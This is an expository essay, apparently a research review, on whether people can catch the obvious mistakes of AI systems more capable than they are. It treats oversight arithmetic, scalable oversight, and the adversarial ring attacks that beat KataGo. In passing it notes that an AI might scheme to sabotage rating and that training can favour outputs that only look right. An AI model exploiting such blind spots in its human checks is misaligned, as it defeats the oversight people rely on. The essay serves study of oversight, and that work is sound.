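# Can People Catch the Obvious Mistakes of AI Systems More Capable Than They Are?

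## What it means for a person to catch a stronger system's mistake

KataGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go better than any human professional. In 2022 an amateur player, Kellin Pelrine, beat it by slowly surrounding a large ring of its stones. The program rated the stones as nearly indestructible until it was too late to save them. A decent amateur playing KataGo's side would have seen the danger and defended.

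Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, conclude that a system can outplay top professionals in ordinary games and still do worse than an amateur in particular positions. The same may hold outside Go. This matters because plans for using AI safely usually rely on a person to check the output, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk systems. Yet the people checking are often worse at the task than the system. Whether they can catch its obvious mistakes reliably enough to be a safeguard depends on whether they could see an error at all, and on whether they do notice it and act on it when the AI's answer is already on the screen.

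An overseer is a person who checks an AI system's output and can accept, reject or correct it, such as a radiologist reviewing an AI-written scan report or an engineer approving code that a model wrote. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses "human oversight" more broadly, to include developers who watch a system's performance drift over months and compliance officers who order retraining. Catching obvious mistakes mainly belongs to what the paper calls real-time oversight, where someone can still stop or change a single output before it does harm.

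Common sense here means the everyday perception, knowledge and judgement that most people have without special training in the task. In Go and in medicine, where an untrained person can judge very little, it means the basic competence of an amateur player or an ordinary clinician. The capability gap is how much more accurate or skilled the system is than its overseer on the task as a whole. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, for example, human experts get roughly 65% right and the leading model of 2026 roughly 94%, according to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*.

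A human-legible failure is an error that a person with ordinary competence can recognise from what is in front of them, in the time they have. The same error can therefore be legible in one situation and not in another. Someone with the source open can easily spot an invented quotation, but someone who has only the summary can't. A reviewer can find a wrong sign in ten lines of code, but probably not in forty thousand lines with a release due that afternoon.

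### Better on average, worse somewhere

Suppose an AI system answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and a person answers 70 correctly. The 20-point capability gap doesn't show how the person did on the ten questions the system got wrong. The person may have missed all ten, which would make them useless as a check on the system. Or they may have got all ten right, along with 60 of the 90 the system got right, in which case the pair could in principle score 100.

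This is true only in principle, though. A person who got all ten right also got 30 questions wrong that the system got right, so always preferring the person's answer would fix ten errors and add 30 new ones.

There is no particular reason for a stronger system and a person to make the same mistakes. Gleave and colleagues distinguish average-case capability, which is performance in the situations a system typically trains on, from worst-case robustness, and argue that robustness lags behind. Opponents can beat KataGo with ring-shaped groups, but these rarely come up in human games, so its excellent results against ordinary opponents did not reveal this weakness. People's mistakes have other causes, such as fatigue or ignorance.

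### From a visible error to a correction

Gaube and colleagues describe the overseer's job as a chain. The relevant cues have to reach the person, who has to detect and interpret them, and who then needs both the ability and a practical way to intervene. For obvious mistakes, four conditions cover the ground:

- the error is visible to a person;
- a person is looking;
- that person notices the error with the AI's answer in view;
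- somebody acts on the objection, without so many false alarms that the objections do more harm than good.

All four have to hold. If each holds 80% of the time when the ones before it hold, all four hold only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

Whether an error is visible depends partly on the error and partly on what the overseer gets to see. A clinician can compare the AI's verdict with the head scan only if they have the scan too. Attacks on Go programs, and benchmarks made of questions that people find easy and models get wrong, can show that very strong systems make errors a person could see, but not that anybody would be there to see them.

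Often nobody is looking for mistakes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight," and the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), likewise thinks that just including a human is unlikely to prevent harmful automated decisions. In AI development, for example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that this volume threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before the code becomes too hard for experts to understand. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Anthropic reported that as of August 2026 its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development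 work, which means that Claude does most of the task while a human supervises and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can approve work in this sense without understanding it, so even a glaring mistake in the code could get through. Evidence on whether anyone is looking has to come mostly from reports of real use, because participants in experiments are paid to look.

A person can also look at an error and miss it. Over-reliance means accepting an AI's wrong answer that one would have got right alone; researchers in medicine and aviation call it automation bias. The World Economic Forum article cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots had the information they needed to catch a fault but still had error rates of around 55%. The article argues more broadly that overseers lose competence when a system takes over the task, because they no longer get the practice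 that maintains it. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. However, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points to cases where operators did catch automated systems' errors, and describes the research overall as mixed. Clinical trials that give doctors wrong AI advice test for over-reliance directly, as do rating experiments that compare people with and without AI help.

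An overseer's objection is informative only if the overseer doesn't object to everything. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, borrow a distinction from signal detection theory, a psychological account of how people pick out signals from noise. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily the person reports an error, given the same evidence. An overseer who can't tell wrong answers from right ones can still catch nearly all the errors by rejecting nearly every answer. Judging an overseer therefore requires both the catch rate, the share of the AI's errors to which the overseer objects, and the false-alarm rate, the share of its correct answers to which the overseer objects.

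When a system is usually right, false alarms can outnumber justified objections. If it gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, an overseer who catches 80% of the errors and objects to 10% of the correct answers will raise 40 justified objections and 95 unjustified ones. About seven in ten objections will be mistaken, and whoever receives them may soon stop reading them. The overseer also needs enough standing to be heard, and Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. Probability theory can show when objections do more good than harm, and chess provides practical evidence because people have long played alongside engines they could overrule.

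### Scalable oversight

Developers use human judgement to build AI systems as well as to catch their bad answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards whatever they prefer. Developers also use human judgements to test models and to train the AI raters that now do some of the rating. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement". A rater who misses an error may therefore reward it, which teaches the model to produce work that only looks good.

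This dependence becomes less reliable as systems improve. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023 that the assumption that humans can evaluate what a system is doing "will no longer be true". In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he gave the example of a model that writes an entire code base full of subtle bugs, which people have never been very good at finding.

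Scalable oversight is the search for ways around this, usually with AI help. A standard definition from 2022, which Bodkin and colleagues quote, describes the task as overseeing AI that may be better than people at most of the skills a job requires. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, prefer the name "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also mean spreading oversight over a great many inputs. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments instead of the underlying task. In recursive reward modelling, developers build layers of AI evaluators that ultimately rest on human judgement. Steinhardt (2026), in *Oversight Foundation Models*, wants to train assistants solely to understand other models and report back in terms people can act on. These methods leave the final judgement to a person but are meant to make the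 question easier to answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as primarily theoretical, and Bodkin and colleagues find no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production.

### Three positions on the human contribution

A reader can hold more than one of the positions that follow. For example, someone can consistently think that people add something useful now but will be unable to see the errors of later systems.

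Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, expect people to keep a useful and different view. Their goal is complementarity, in which a person and an AI together do better than the better of the two alone, and their own fact-checking experiment achieved it. They expect this to last partly because AI might keep specific weaknesses in fields where it is better overall (they call the frontier "jagged"), and the model's low confidence can help locate them. A team of people and AI may also be harder to game, since an output that exploits the blind spots of one still has to get past the other. They add that people are by definition more accurate than any AI about what people want, and that somebody has to keep asking them because their values keep changing. Finally, they argue that a capable AI might scheme to sabotage the rating process, and that although people scheme too, institutions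 have far more experience of guarding against them.

Only the argument from capabilities is about people seeing errors that the system misses. The argument from trust could hold even if the overseer judged every question worse than the system did, because an independent check has some value when the system may be dishonest. Jain and colleagues say that people may retain complementary abilities, but they call complementarity a moving target.

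On the opposing view, the human contribution becomes negligible as systems improve. The essayist Gwern argued this bluntly in an online discussion reposted in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018). Gwern wrote that it should have been obvious that chess engines would keep improving until the "centaur", a human and a machine playing as a team, became "a net liability". Gwern estimated that the centaur era lasted barely a decade in chess and a year at best in Go. One reader objected that nobody can generalise so easily from games with complete information and limited options to the whole range of human work. Gwern replied that the economist Tyler Cowen and the former chess champion Garry Kasparov had generalised from exactly those games when they liked the lesson. That is a fair criticism of Cowen and Kasparov, but it doesn't answer the objection. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic,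 has since applied the chess precedent to programming. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*, he said that software engineers are in a "centaur phase" that may be "very brief".

Calling a person's contribution noise is different from calling it a liability. Someone who always plays the engine's move can't do worse than the engine, so a person becomes a liability only by overruling it wrongly too often. In either case, there is a structural reason to expect the human contribution to shrink. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* observes that many AI systems are built mainly to make better decisions than human experts, who are the obvious candidates to oversee them.

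Other writers worry more about which errors people catch than about how many. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that when a person can read a transcript and tell whether something went wrong, developers can fix the problem and try again. But a system smarter than its overseers may do things they can't follow, with problems "too subtle for you to catch", and then developers have no reliable signal to work from.

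*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which concerns AI agents that do safety research, argues that optimisation pressure reduces the mistakes that reviewers catch, so those that remain are concentrated among the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. The paper also predicts that the agents' errors will not resemble human mistakes, so a reviewer's experience would be a poor guide to them. Because the agents share weights and training data, their outputs may be more correlated than those of human researchers, so a second agent may well miss what the first one missed.

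On this view, people can catch obvious mistakes, but their success is little evidence about the errors that remain. A measured catch rate can't settle the question by itself, because it counts only the errors that somebody eventually recognised.

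## When a less accurate judge can still improve the result

Suppose a person and an AI system answer the same questions. If both are right, or both are wrong, it makes no difference whose answer counts. The choice matters only when one is right and the other is wrong. Shi and colleagues have names for these cases:

- opportunity: Ω = P(person right, AI wrong)
- risk: R = P(person wrong, AI right)

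A perfect chooser would see both answers and pick a correct one whenever there is one. It would be right whenever the AI is right and whenever only the person is right, so its accuracy would be P(AI right) + Ω. By the same reasoning, its accuracy would also equal P(person right) + R. The chooser would therefore beat the AI by Ω and the person by R. Its advantage over the better of the two would be min(Ω, R), which is Ω when the AI is better.

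Setting the two expressions equal also shows that R − Ω is the capability gap, measured in accuracy. For the earlier pair, an AI that is right 90% of the time and a person who is right 70% of the time, R is 20 points larger than Ω, and Ω can't be more than 10 points because the AI is wrong only 10% of the time. So the most a human check could add shrinks as the AI improves, even if the person catches every error.

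### Why correlation matters as much as accuracy

If the AI's mistakes had nothing to do with the person's, the person would get 70% of the AI's errors right, just as they do with everything else, and Ω would be 0.7 × 0.1, or 7 points. Usually, though, some questions are hard for everyone. Shi and colleagues allow for this by writing

Ω = P(person right) × P(AI wrong) − C

where C is the covariance of the errors, meaning how much more often the two are wrong together than they would be if their errors were independent. R falls by the same C. Take a person who is right 80% of the time but whose errors mostly coincide with the AI's, so that C is 6 points. Ω is then only 2 points. Someone who is right just 60% of the time but errs independently offers 6 points. The second person is much worse at the task and potentially three times as useful as a check.

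Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out how accuracy and correlation trade off. In their model each judge has a score for every possible answer, which consists of a signal favouring the correct answer plus some noise. Call the strength of the signal relative to the noise h for the person and m for the machine, and let ρ be the correlation between their noise. If a statistician who knows all these quantities combines the scores in the best possible way, the accuracy of the pair rises with

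r(person, machine) = √[(h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²)]

For two equally good machines with correlation ρ′, this reduces to r(machine, machine) = m × √[2 / (1 + ρ′)], and the formula for two people has the same form. Steyvers and colleagues count a human–machine pair as complementary when

r(person, machine) > max{r(person, person), r(machine, machine)}

A less accurate person is worth adding if they contribute more than a second machine would, which depends on how accurate they are and how much their mistakes differ from the first machine's. This standard is unusual, because complementarity normally means that the person and the machine together do better than either would alone.

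To test the model, Steyvers and colleagues had 145 people and five image-recognition networks sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. The correlation was about 0.33 between people and networks, 0.62 between people, and 0.71 between different networks. With those values in the formula, a person is a better partner for a network than a second network is if the person's signal is at least about 72% as strong as the network's. If the person's errors were uncorrelated with the network's, 41% would be enough. Consistent with this, the researchers found that only a fairly narrow range of accuracy differences produced complementarity.

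The same formula gives the comparison with the machine alone, whose r is simply m. A person with half the machine's signal strength raises r by 12% when ρ is 0, but by less than 2% when ρ is 0.33. At ρ = 0.5 they add nothing at all. In general the person's opinion deserves positive weight only if h/m is greater than ρ. (Below that point the best policy, oddly, is to lean slightly against the person, because their opinion mostly reveals the noise that the two share.)

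That experiment used old networks such as AlexNet. Language models learn from human writing, so their errors may well be more like people's. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared forecasts by people and by language models and found that their errors were positively correlated. Telling the model to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it.

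Byun and Wilder also prove that, under positive correlation, a decision-maker who doesn't know how good a second opinion is can be sure of gaining from it only if it is good enough, and their own judgement bad enough, to outweigh the correlation. Their decision-maker is a person deciding whether to use an AI's forecast, but the algebra is the same with the roles swapped. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly finds that complementarity exists only within a range of AI capability, which narrows as the person's information and the AI's overlap more. Above that range, it is better to bypass the person.

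### Without the perfect chooser

The example of a coin flip shows how much the perfect chooser contributes to these figures. On yes-or-no questions, a coin flip gives the right answer to half of the questions the AI gets wrong, so for an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, the coin has an Ω of 5 points. Because the coin's answers are random, that whole gain comes from the chooser. A real overseer has to decide when to object without knowing who is right.

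Suppose the same system, which gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, is answering yes-or-no questions. The overseer now catches half of the errors and, as before, objects to 10% of the correct answers. Rejecting one answer means adopting the other, so following every objection fixes 25 answers and spoils 95. Accuracy drops from 95% to 88%.

In general, let e be the AI's error rate, c the overseer's catch rate and f the false-alarm rate. Following every objection fixes a share e × c of all cases and spoils a share (1 − e) × f. It does more good than harm if

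e × c > (1 − e) × f, which is the same as f / c < e / (1 − e)

When errors are rare, the right-hand side is roughly the error rate itself, so the condition tightens as the system improves.

| AI's error rate | Highest tolerable false-alarm rate, catching 50% of errors | Highest tolerable false-alarm rate, catching all errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 0.51% | 1.0% |
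| 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.50% |

If an overseer catches half the errors of a system that is wrong 5% of the time, their objections improve the result on two-answer questions only if they object to fewer than about 2.6% of its correct answers. If the system is wrong only 0.5% of the time, the limit falls to about 0.25%, or one in 400. Catching every error instead of half only doubles the limit. The limit is lower on questions with more than two possible answers, since an overseer who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one.

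If the overseer objects whenever they would have answered differently, then e × c equals Ω and (1 − e) × f equals R, and R is larger than Ω whenever the AI is more accurate. So on yes-or-no questions, a weaker overseer who acts on every disagreement always makes the result worse. To improve it, they have to let many disagreements pass and object only where they are unusually likely to be right.

This is why obvious mistakes are a promising target. Suppose an overseer who objects only to glaring errors catches just 10% of the AI's mistakes, but objects to only one correct answer in 1,000. If the AI's error rate is 5%, they fix five answers in 1,000 and spoil about one, which is far better than the keener overseer did. But they would still make a very good system worse, because at a 0.5% error rate they would spoil about two answers for each one they fixed.

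Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) give similar advice in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They assume that everyone's confidence is calibrated, so that a person who is 80% sure is right 80% of the time. They prove that any fixed rule for turning several parties' confidence into a yes-or-no decision will sometimes do worse than the least accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same party. Averaging, majority voting and following whoever is most confident all have this defect. The exception is that one party can safely make the decisions while another overrides only "obvious" errors, provided that the second party is completely sure of them.

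Being very sure isn't enough to justify overruling the AI. Suppose an overseer feels 95% sure about each of 100 answers and is right about 95 of them, and the AI disagrees on only six. Those six may include all five of the overseer's mistakes, in which case overruling the AI would be wrong five times out of six. This is the worst case, and a rule that lets a very confident overseer overrule the AI may work well in a particular hospital, but we can't tell from the confidence figures alone that it will.

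*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives a general break-even point for cases where the AI is more accurate than the person and the final decision always follows any answer they agree on. The combination then beats both of them if and only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person overrules it. In the example above, the AI was wrong in 25 of 120 such cases, or 21%.

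They applied this to seven sets of diagnoses in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision. The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in four of the sets, all of which used a simulated AI. In those four, 39% to 49% of the overrides were right, and the final diagnoses were less accurate than the AI's.

Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts suggest that people overruled the AI too readily. In a study of knee scans, radiologists whose first answer was right stuck to it against wrong advice in 202 of 223 cases, so they were hardly discouraged. But radiologists whose first answer was wrong also stuck to it against correct advice, in 238 of 284 cases. The meta-analysis of 106 studies mentioned earlier fits the arithmetic too. According to *The Past and Future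 of AI Scientists* (2026), it found that human involvement frequently lowered performance when the AI was already better.

### Better uses of an objection

So far, every objection has reversed the AI's answer. An objection could instead trigger a second look, for example by a specialist. The overseer in the example flags 120 of the 1,000 cases, of which 25 are real errors. If the specialist judges 90% of the flagged cases correctly, they fix 22 or 23 errors and spoil 9 or 10 correct answers, and accuracy rises from 95% to about 96.3%. To break even, the specialist has to judge about 79% of the flagged cases correctly. For a system with a 0.5% error rate, the same overseer would flag about 102 cases to catch two or three errors, and the specialist would have to judge about 97.5% of them correctly to break even. A second look makes the condition much easier to meet, but only if whoever takes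 it has skill or information that the overseer lacked.

The result also depends on what the overseer passes on. In *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010), pairs of people looked for a faint target in brief displays and discussed the answer when they disagreed. The results fitted a model in which partners share only how confident they are. If their individual sensitivities are s₁ and s₂, the pair's sensitivity in this model is (s₁ + s₂)/√2, which is higher than the better partner's only if the weaker partner is more than about 41% as sensitive. Most pairs below that level did worse than their better member.

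If two partners with sensitivities s₁ and s₂ could share the underlying evidence, the pair's sensitivity would be √(s₁² + s₂²), and combining their judgements would never hurt. So "the cited page doesn't exist" is a much more useful objection than "I don't think so", because the next person can check it without trusting the overseer's judgement.

Another option is routing, which uses a rule to decide in each case whose answer counts. The simplest router sends a case to a person when the AI's confidence is low. This saves human effort, but no one reviews the answers that are wrong and confident. If the AI is confident about 20 of its 50 errors, even the most skilled reviewer can't fix those 20. KataGo was confident about stones that were doomed, so a router that relied on its confidence would have left the move to KataGo. Shi and colleagues warn that confidence-based routing may exclude such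 answers from human review.

Comparing the AI's confidence with the person's doesn't solve the problem, because human confidence can mislead in the same way. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) paired people who had answered alone and took the more confident person's answer each time. On an ordinary visual task, these answers were correct 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. But on comparisons of lines and shapes that most people get wrong, they were correct only 19.9% of the time, compared with 26.6% for the better member and 25.2% for the worse one. Koriat concludes that confidence reflects how widely people share an answer, whether or not it is true. For example, when two people are asked whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong.

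Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014), in *Does interaction matter?*, found that following the more confident partner helped only when the weaker partner was more than about 60% as sensitive as the stronger one. Few people overseeing a much stronger AI system would come that close to its ability.

Learning to defer is a more ambitious form of routing. Developers train a router on past cases for which they have the AI's answer, the person's answer and the correct answer, so that it can predict where the person is likely to be right and the AI wrong. The combined system is more accurate than the AI alone as long as the router sends the person more cases from Ω than from R. In principle, the router can also find errors the AI makes confidently, if they follow a pattern. Peng and colleagues conclude that guarantees of success require this kind of joint data. But the data are expensive to collect,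 and a router can't learn from errors that nobody has labelled. Shi and colleagues add that the standard methods treat the person's competence as fixed, although it changes with practice and with the help the system gives.

Finally, mistakes don't all cost the same. If missing an error costs L times as much as spoiling a correct answer, the break-even condition becomes

f / c < L × e / (1 − e)

The overseer who spoils 95 answers to fix 25 is then worth following if L is more than 3.8. If the error rate is 0.5%, L has to be more than about 40. It could easily be that high if a false alarm means an hour's delay and a missed error means a deleted customer database. If L is 1,000, it makes sense to stop the system even when the chance of an error is about 0.1%.

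Preventing one catastrophe can therefore justify many false alarms, but only where stopping is safe and causes little disruption. A doctor who withholds an urgent treatment because the AI's recommendation looks odd may do as much harm as one who follows a wrong recommendation.

### Is checking easier than producing?

All of this takes the catch rate as given. People often expect even a weak overseer to have a high catch rate because they think checking an answer is easier than producing one. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) identify this as the assumption behind one approach to scalable oversight, in which developers train evaluators on easy problems and then use them to supervise harder ones.

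It is often true. Finding the factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97. Yin and colleagues give a medical case: a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient and still know that it isn't heart disease. They show that this kind of partial knowledge is enough to measure how accurate an AI system is. For each multiple-choice question with K options, they pick one option at random and ask the relevant specialist whether it is the answer. Among the questions where the specialist says no, let q be the share in which the AI also avoided that option. The AI's estimated accuracy is then

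(K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four options and q = 95%, that comes to 85%. The estimate needs about 3.4 times as many labels as one based on known answers. It is also only an average. A specialist who rules out one of four options still can't tell whether the AI picked the right one of the other three.

In other tasks, people can't recognise a correct answer even when they are shown it. Shi and colleagues showed raters up to three candidate answers from a model, in random order, each with a short rationale. In some cases the model's favourite was wrong and another candidate was right. Among raters who chose a candidate in these cases, only 11% picked the right one on a test of whether a model was lying, and 16% on a test of which reply in a conversation someone had preferred, both worse than choosing at random. The rationales may be part of the reason, since a fluent argument for a wrong answer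 can make people more likely to accept it.

It can be easier to reject an answer than to accept it. A checker can reject a research summary after finding one invented quotation. To accept it, the checker must know that every quotation is real and that nothing important is missing, and may have to redo the research to find out. The claim that checking is easier than doing the work therefore holds best for errors that a person can find in one place, which include many obvious mistakes. It is much less reliable for errors spread across a long piece of work, or errors that survive because training favoured outputs that look right.

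### The missing numbers

Researchers have to measure Ω, R, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, because theory doesn't determine them. Separate accuracy scores for the person and the AI give only the difference R − Ω, so researchers need to record both parties' answers to the same questions. Even then, Ω measured on people working alone may overstate how much those people would correct when they can see the AI's answer.

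Better systems are also harder to study. If a system errs 0.5% of the time, researchers need about 20,000 cases to see 100 errors, and they must know the right answer to every one. Experimenters usually avoid this by choosing questions the AI does badly on. Shi and colleagues, for instance, looked for datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. This makes the rates measurable, but an overseer who sees an error in every third answer may be far more alert than one who sees an error in every 200th, and only the second must avoid nearly all false alarms to improve the result.

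## Go: attacks that exploit mistakes amateurs can see

A very strong system rarely makes mistakes in ordinary use, but researchers can sometimes provoke them. They have done this to Go programs in thousands of games. Go suits this research because the best programs are far stronger than professionals in ordinary play, every game ends in a score, and an experienced player can usually identify the losing move.

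### Stones, liberties and rings

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. Players can also pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row. The player whose stones occupy and surround more points wins.

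A player can rescue a threatened group by connecting it to a safe one, or by capturing some of the enemy stones next to it, which opens new liberties. Most groups are chains or branching shapes. Occasionally a group connects back to itself and forms a ring with enemy stones inside, and the same rules apply to it as to any other group.

The attack on KataGo exploits these rings. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe it roughly as follows:

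1. The attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring.
2. The attacker surrounds the ring from outside.
3. The attacker makes the capture certain before KataGo defends, while holding enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

In one typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move, and a strong human in its place would also have been well ahead. At move 20, the attacker started a small group of stones in one quarter of the board that looked dead by any normal judgement. From move 74, the attacker spent more than a hundred moves closing in on the ring of stones KataGo had formed around this group. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin with any of several straightforward moves, but it played elsewhere and lost. The team's Go expert thought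 that even someone who had been playing for a few months might have found one of those moves.

In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and then fell sharply, often just one move before the capture.

### How the researchers found it

KataGo's neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and its search procedure uses the network to look ahead. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before choosing a move. Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network of mid-2022, which they estimate was already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move.

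Programs like KataGo learn by playing against themselves. Wang and colleagues instead trained a new program, the adversary, in games against fixed copies of KataGo, and it learned only from its own moves. The adversary had gray-box access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply but couldn't read the numbers inside the network. It began by playing at random and trained first against old, weak versions of KataGo, then against later versions with more and more search.

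The first adversary trained this way exploited a technicality. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while stray enemy stones were still in KataGo's territory. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them, but under the computer rules in use, KataGo lost because of them. The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early and ran the training again. The second adversary discovered the ring attack. Training it took about 14% of the computing power that they estimated had gone into KataGo.

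This adversary beat KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move. KataGo improved only slowly with more search. The adversary still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo had a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 games at ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The team also took five positions in which KataGo, with a million visits, had missed its last chance to win, and reran the search with a billion visits. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

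The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but novices can beat the adversary. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it as both Black and White. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level.

Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against another top program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. Pelrine, the team's Go expert and the amateur who beat KataGo in 2022, did much better with the same idea. After studying the adversary's games, he won 14 of 15 games without computer help against the strongest KataGo bot on KGS. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Others have since used ring attacks to beat several more programs.

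People had been playing against KataGo and studying their games with it since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness. People probably missed the ring attack because the positions involved are so rare in normal play. Once a program had found it, a person could understand it, explain it and use it.

### What went wrong inside the network

To look for the cause, the researchers compared pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. They chose pairs where this made almost no difference to the game, with the same groups safe and the same best next move. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions completely differently.

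A network like KataGo's processes the board in a series of layers, each computing many numerical maps of the board called channels. When the ring was complete, a few channels in layer 26 changed across the whole board. The same channels changed when KataGo's developer, David Wu, later trained the program on ring positions. The retrained versions began to differ noticeably at about layer 21, so Wang and colleagues do not call layer 26 the root of the problem.

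Wu has suggested that KataGo makes this mistake because its network learned to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on some large shapes. Rings are rare in the games KataGo plays against itself, so training did little to correct the method. A person can count a ring's liberties the same way as any other group's, so it hardly matters if they have never seen the shape before.

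### Three defences

To fix this weakness, Wu began in December 2022 to start about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from ring positions that he had picked or edited by hand. He later added positions that online players found. Within months the original adversary lost nearly every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

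Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. For one, they ran nine rounds of training, in each of which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained the transformer from scratch by self-play.

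They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defence | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attack's win rate | Attacker's training compute, relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 network) | "gift" attack, no ring | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Same network | ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Same network | ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
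| Ring positions in training (May 2024 network) | larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Same network | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round arms race | ring | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine-round arms race | ring made of loose connections | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure looks high because the team trained its transformer only briefly. At 65,536 visits, the transformer still played at about the level of a top professional.

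The arms race produced a program that reliably beat every attack it had trained on, as long as it could search a little, but it lost to new attacks. It was also somewhat weaker at ordinary play, and the original KataGo won 66% of games against it at 4,096 visits each. Tseng and colleagues say that the differences between the ring attacks are subtle to a person and hardly affect how difficult they are to defend against. Yet learning to handle one kind of ring helped the program little with the next.

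The transformer makes the same kind of mistake, which rules out the simplest version of the local-method explanation, that convolutional networks are to blame. In one position that the team built on an 11-by-11 board, Black was winning, but the transformer on average gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. Swapping one stone to break the ring reduced that to 1.7%. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own habits may never have to learn what it is missing.

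Repair may still be possible. The defences made successful attacks take more computation, and some of the new attacks work only against a program that searches little. For example, the attack on loosely connected rings won only 4% of games when the program used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

Later designs haven't clearly solved the problem. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that *ResTNet*, a network that combines convolutional and transformer parts, handles ring positions better than a purely convolutional network of similar size but is still vulnerable. KataGo's training has also continued, and its news page lists new software releases in 2025. The results in the table are more than two years old and don't show how a newly trained attack would do against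 the current network.

### How easy is easy?

Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur could defend against their attacks "virtually 100% of the time". The defences are simple. A player can stop the ring attacks in the main experiments by capturing the small enemy group inside the ring before the ring runs out of liberties. In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then can't recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. A person wouldn't offer the stones. To defend against the loosely connected ring, a player only has to avoid filling their own last liberty.

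This is an expert's judgement of the positions, and neither team tested amateurs on them. It is believable because the required sequences of moves are short and concrete, and anyone who knows the rules can check them. But it doesn't apply to every ring, since capturing races between large groups can be hard even for professionals. The attacks happened to use cases that people find simple.

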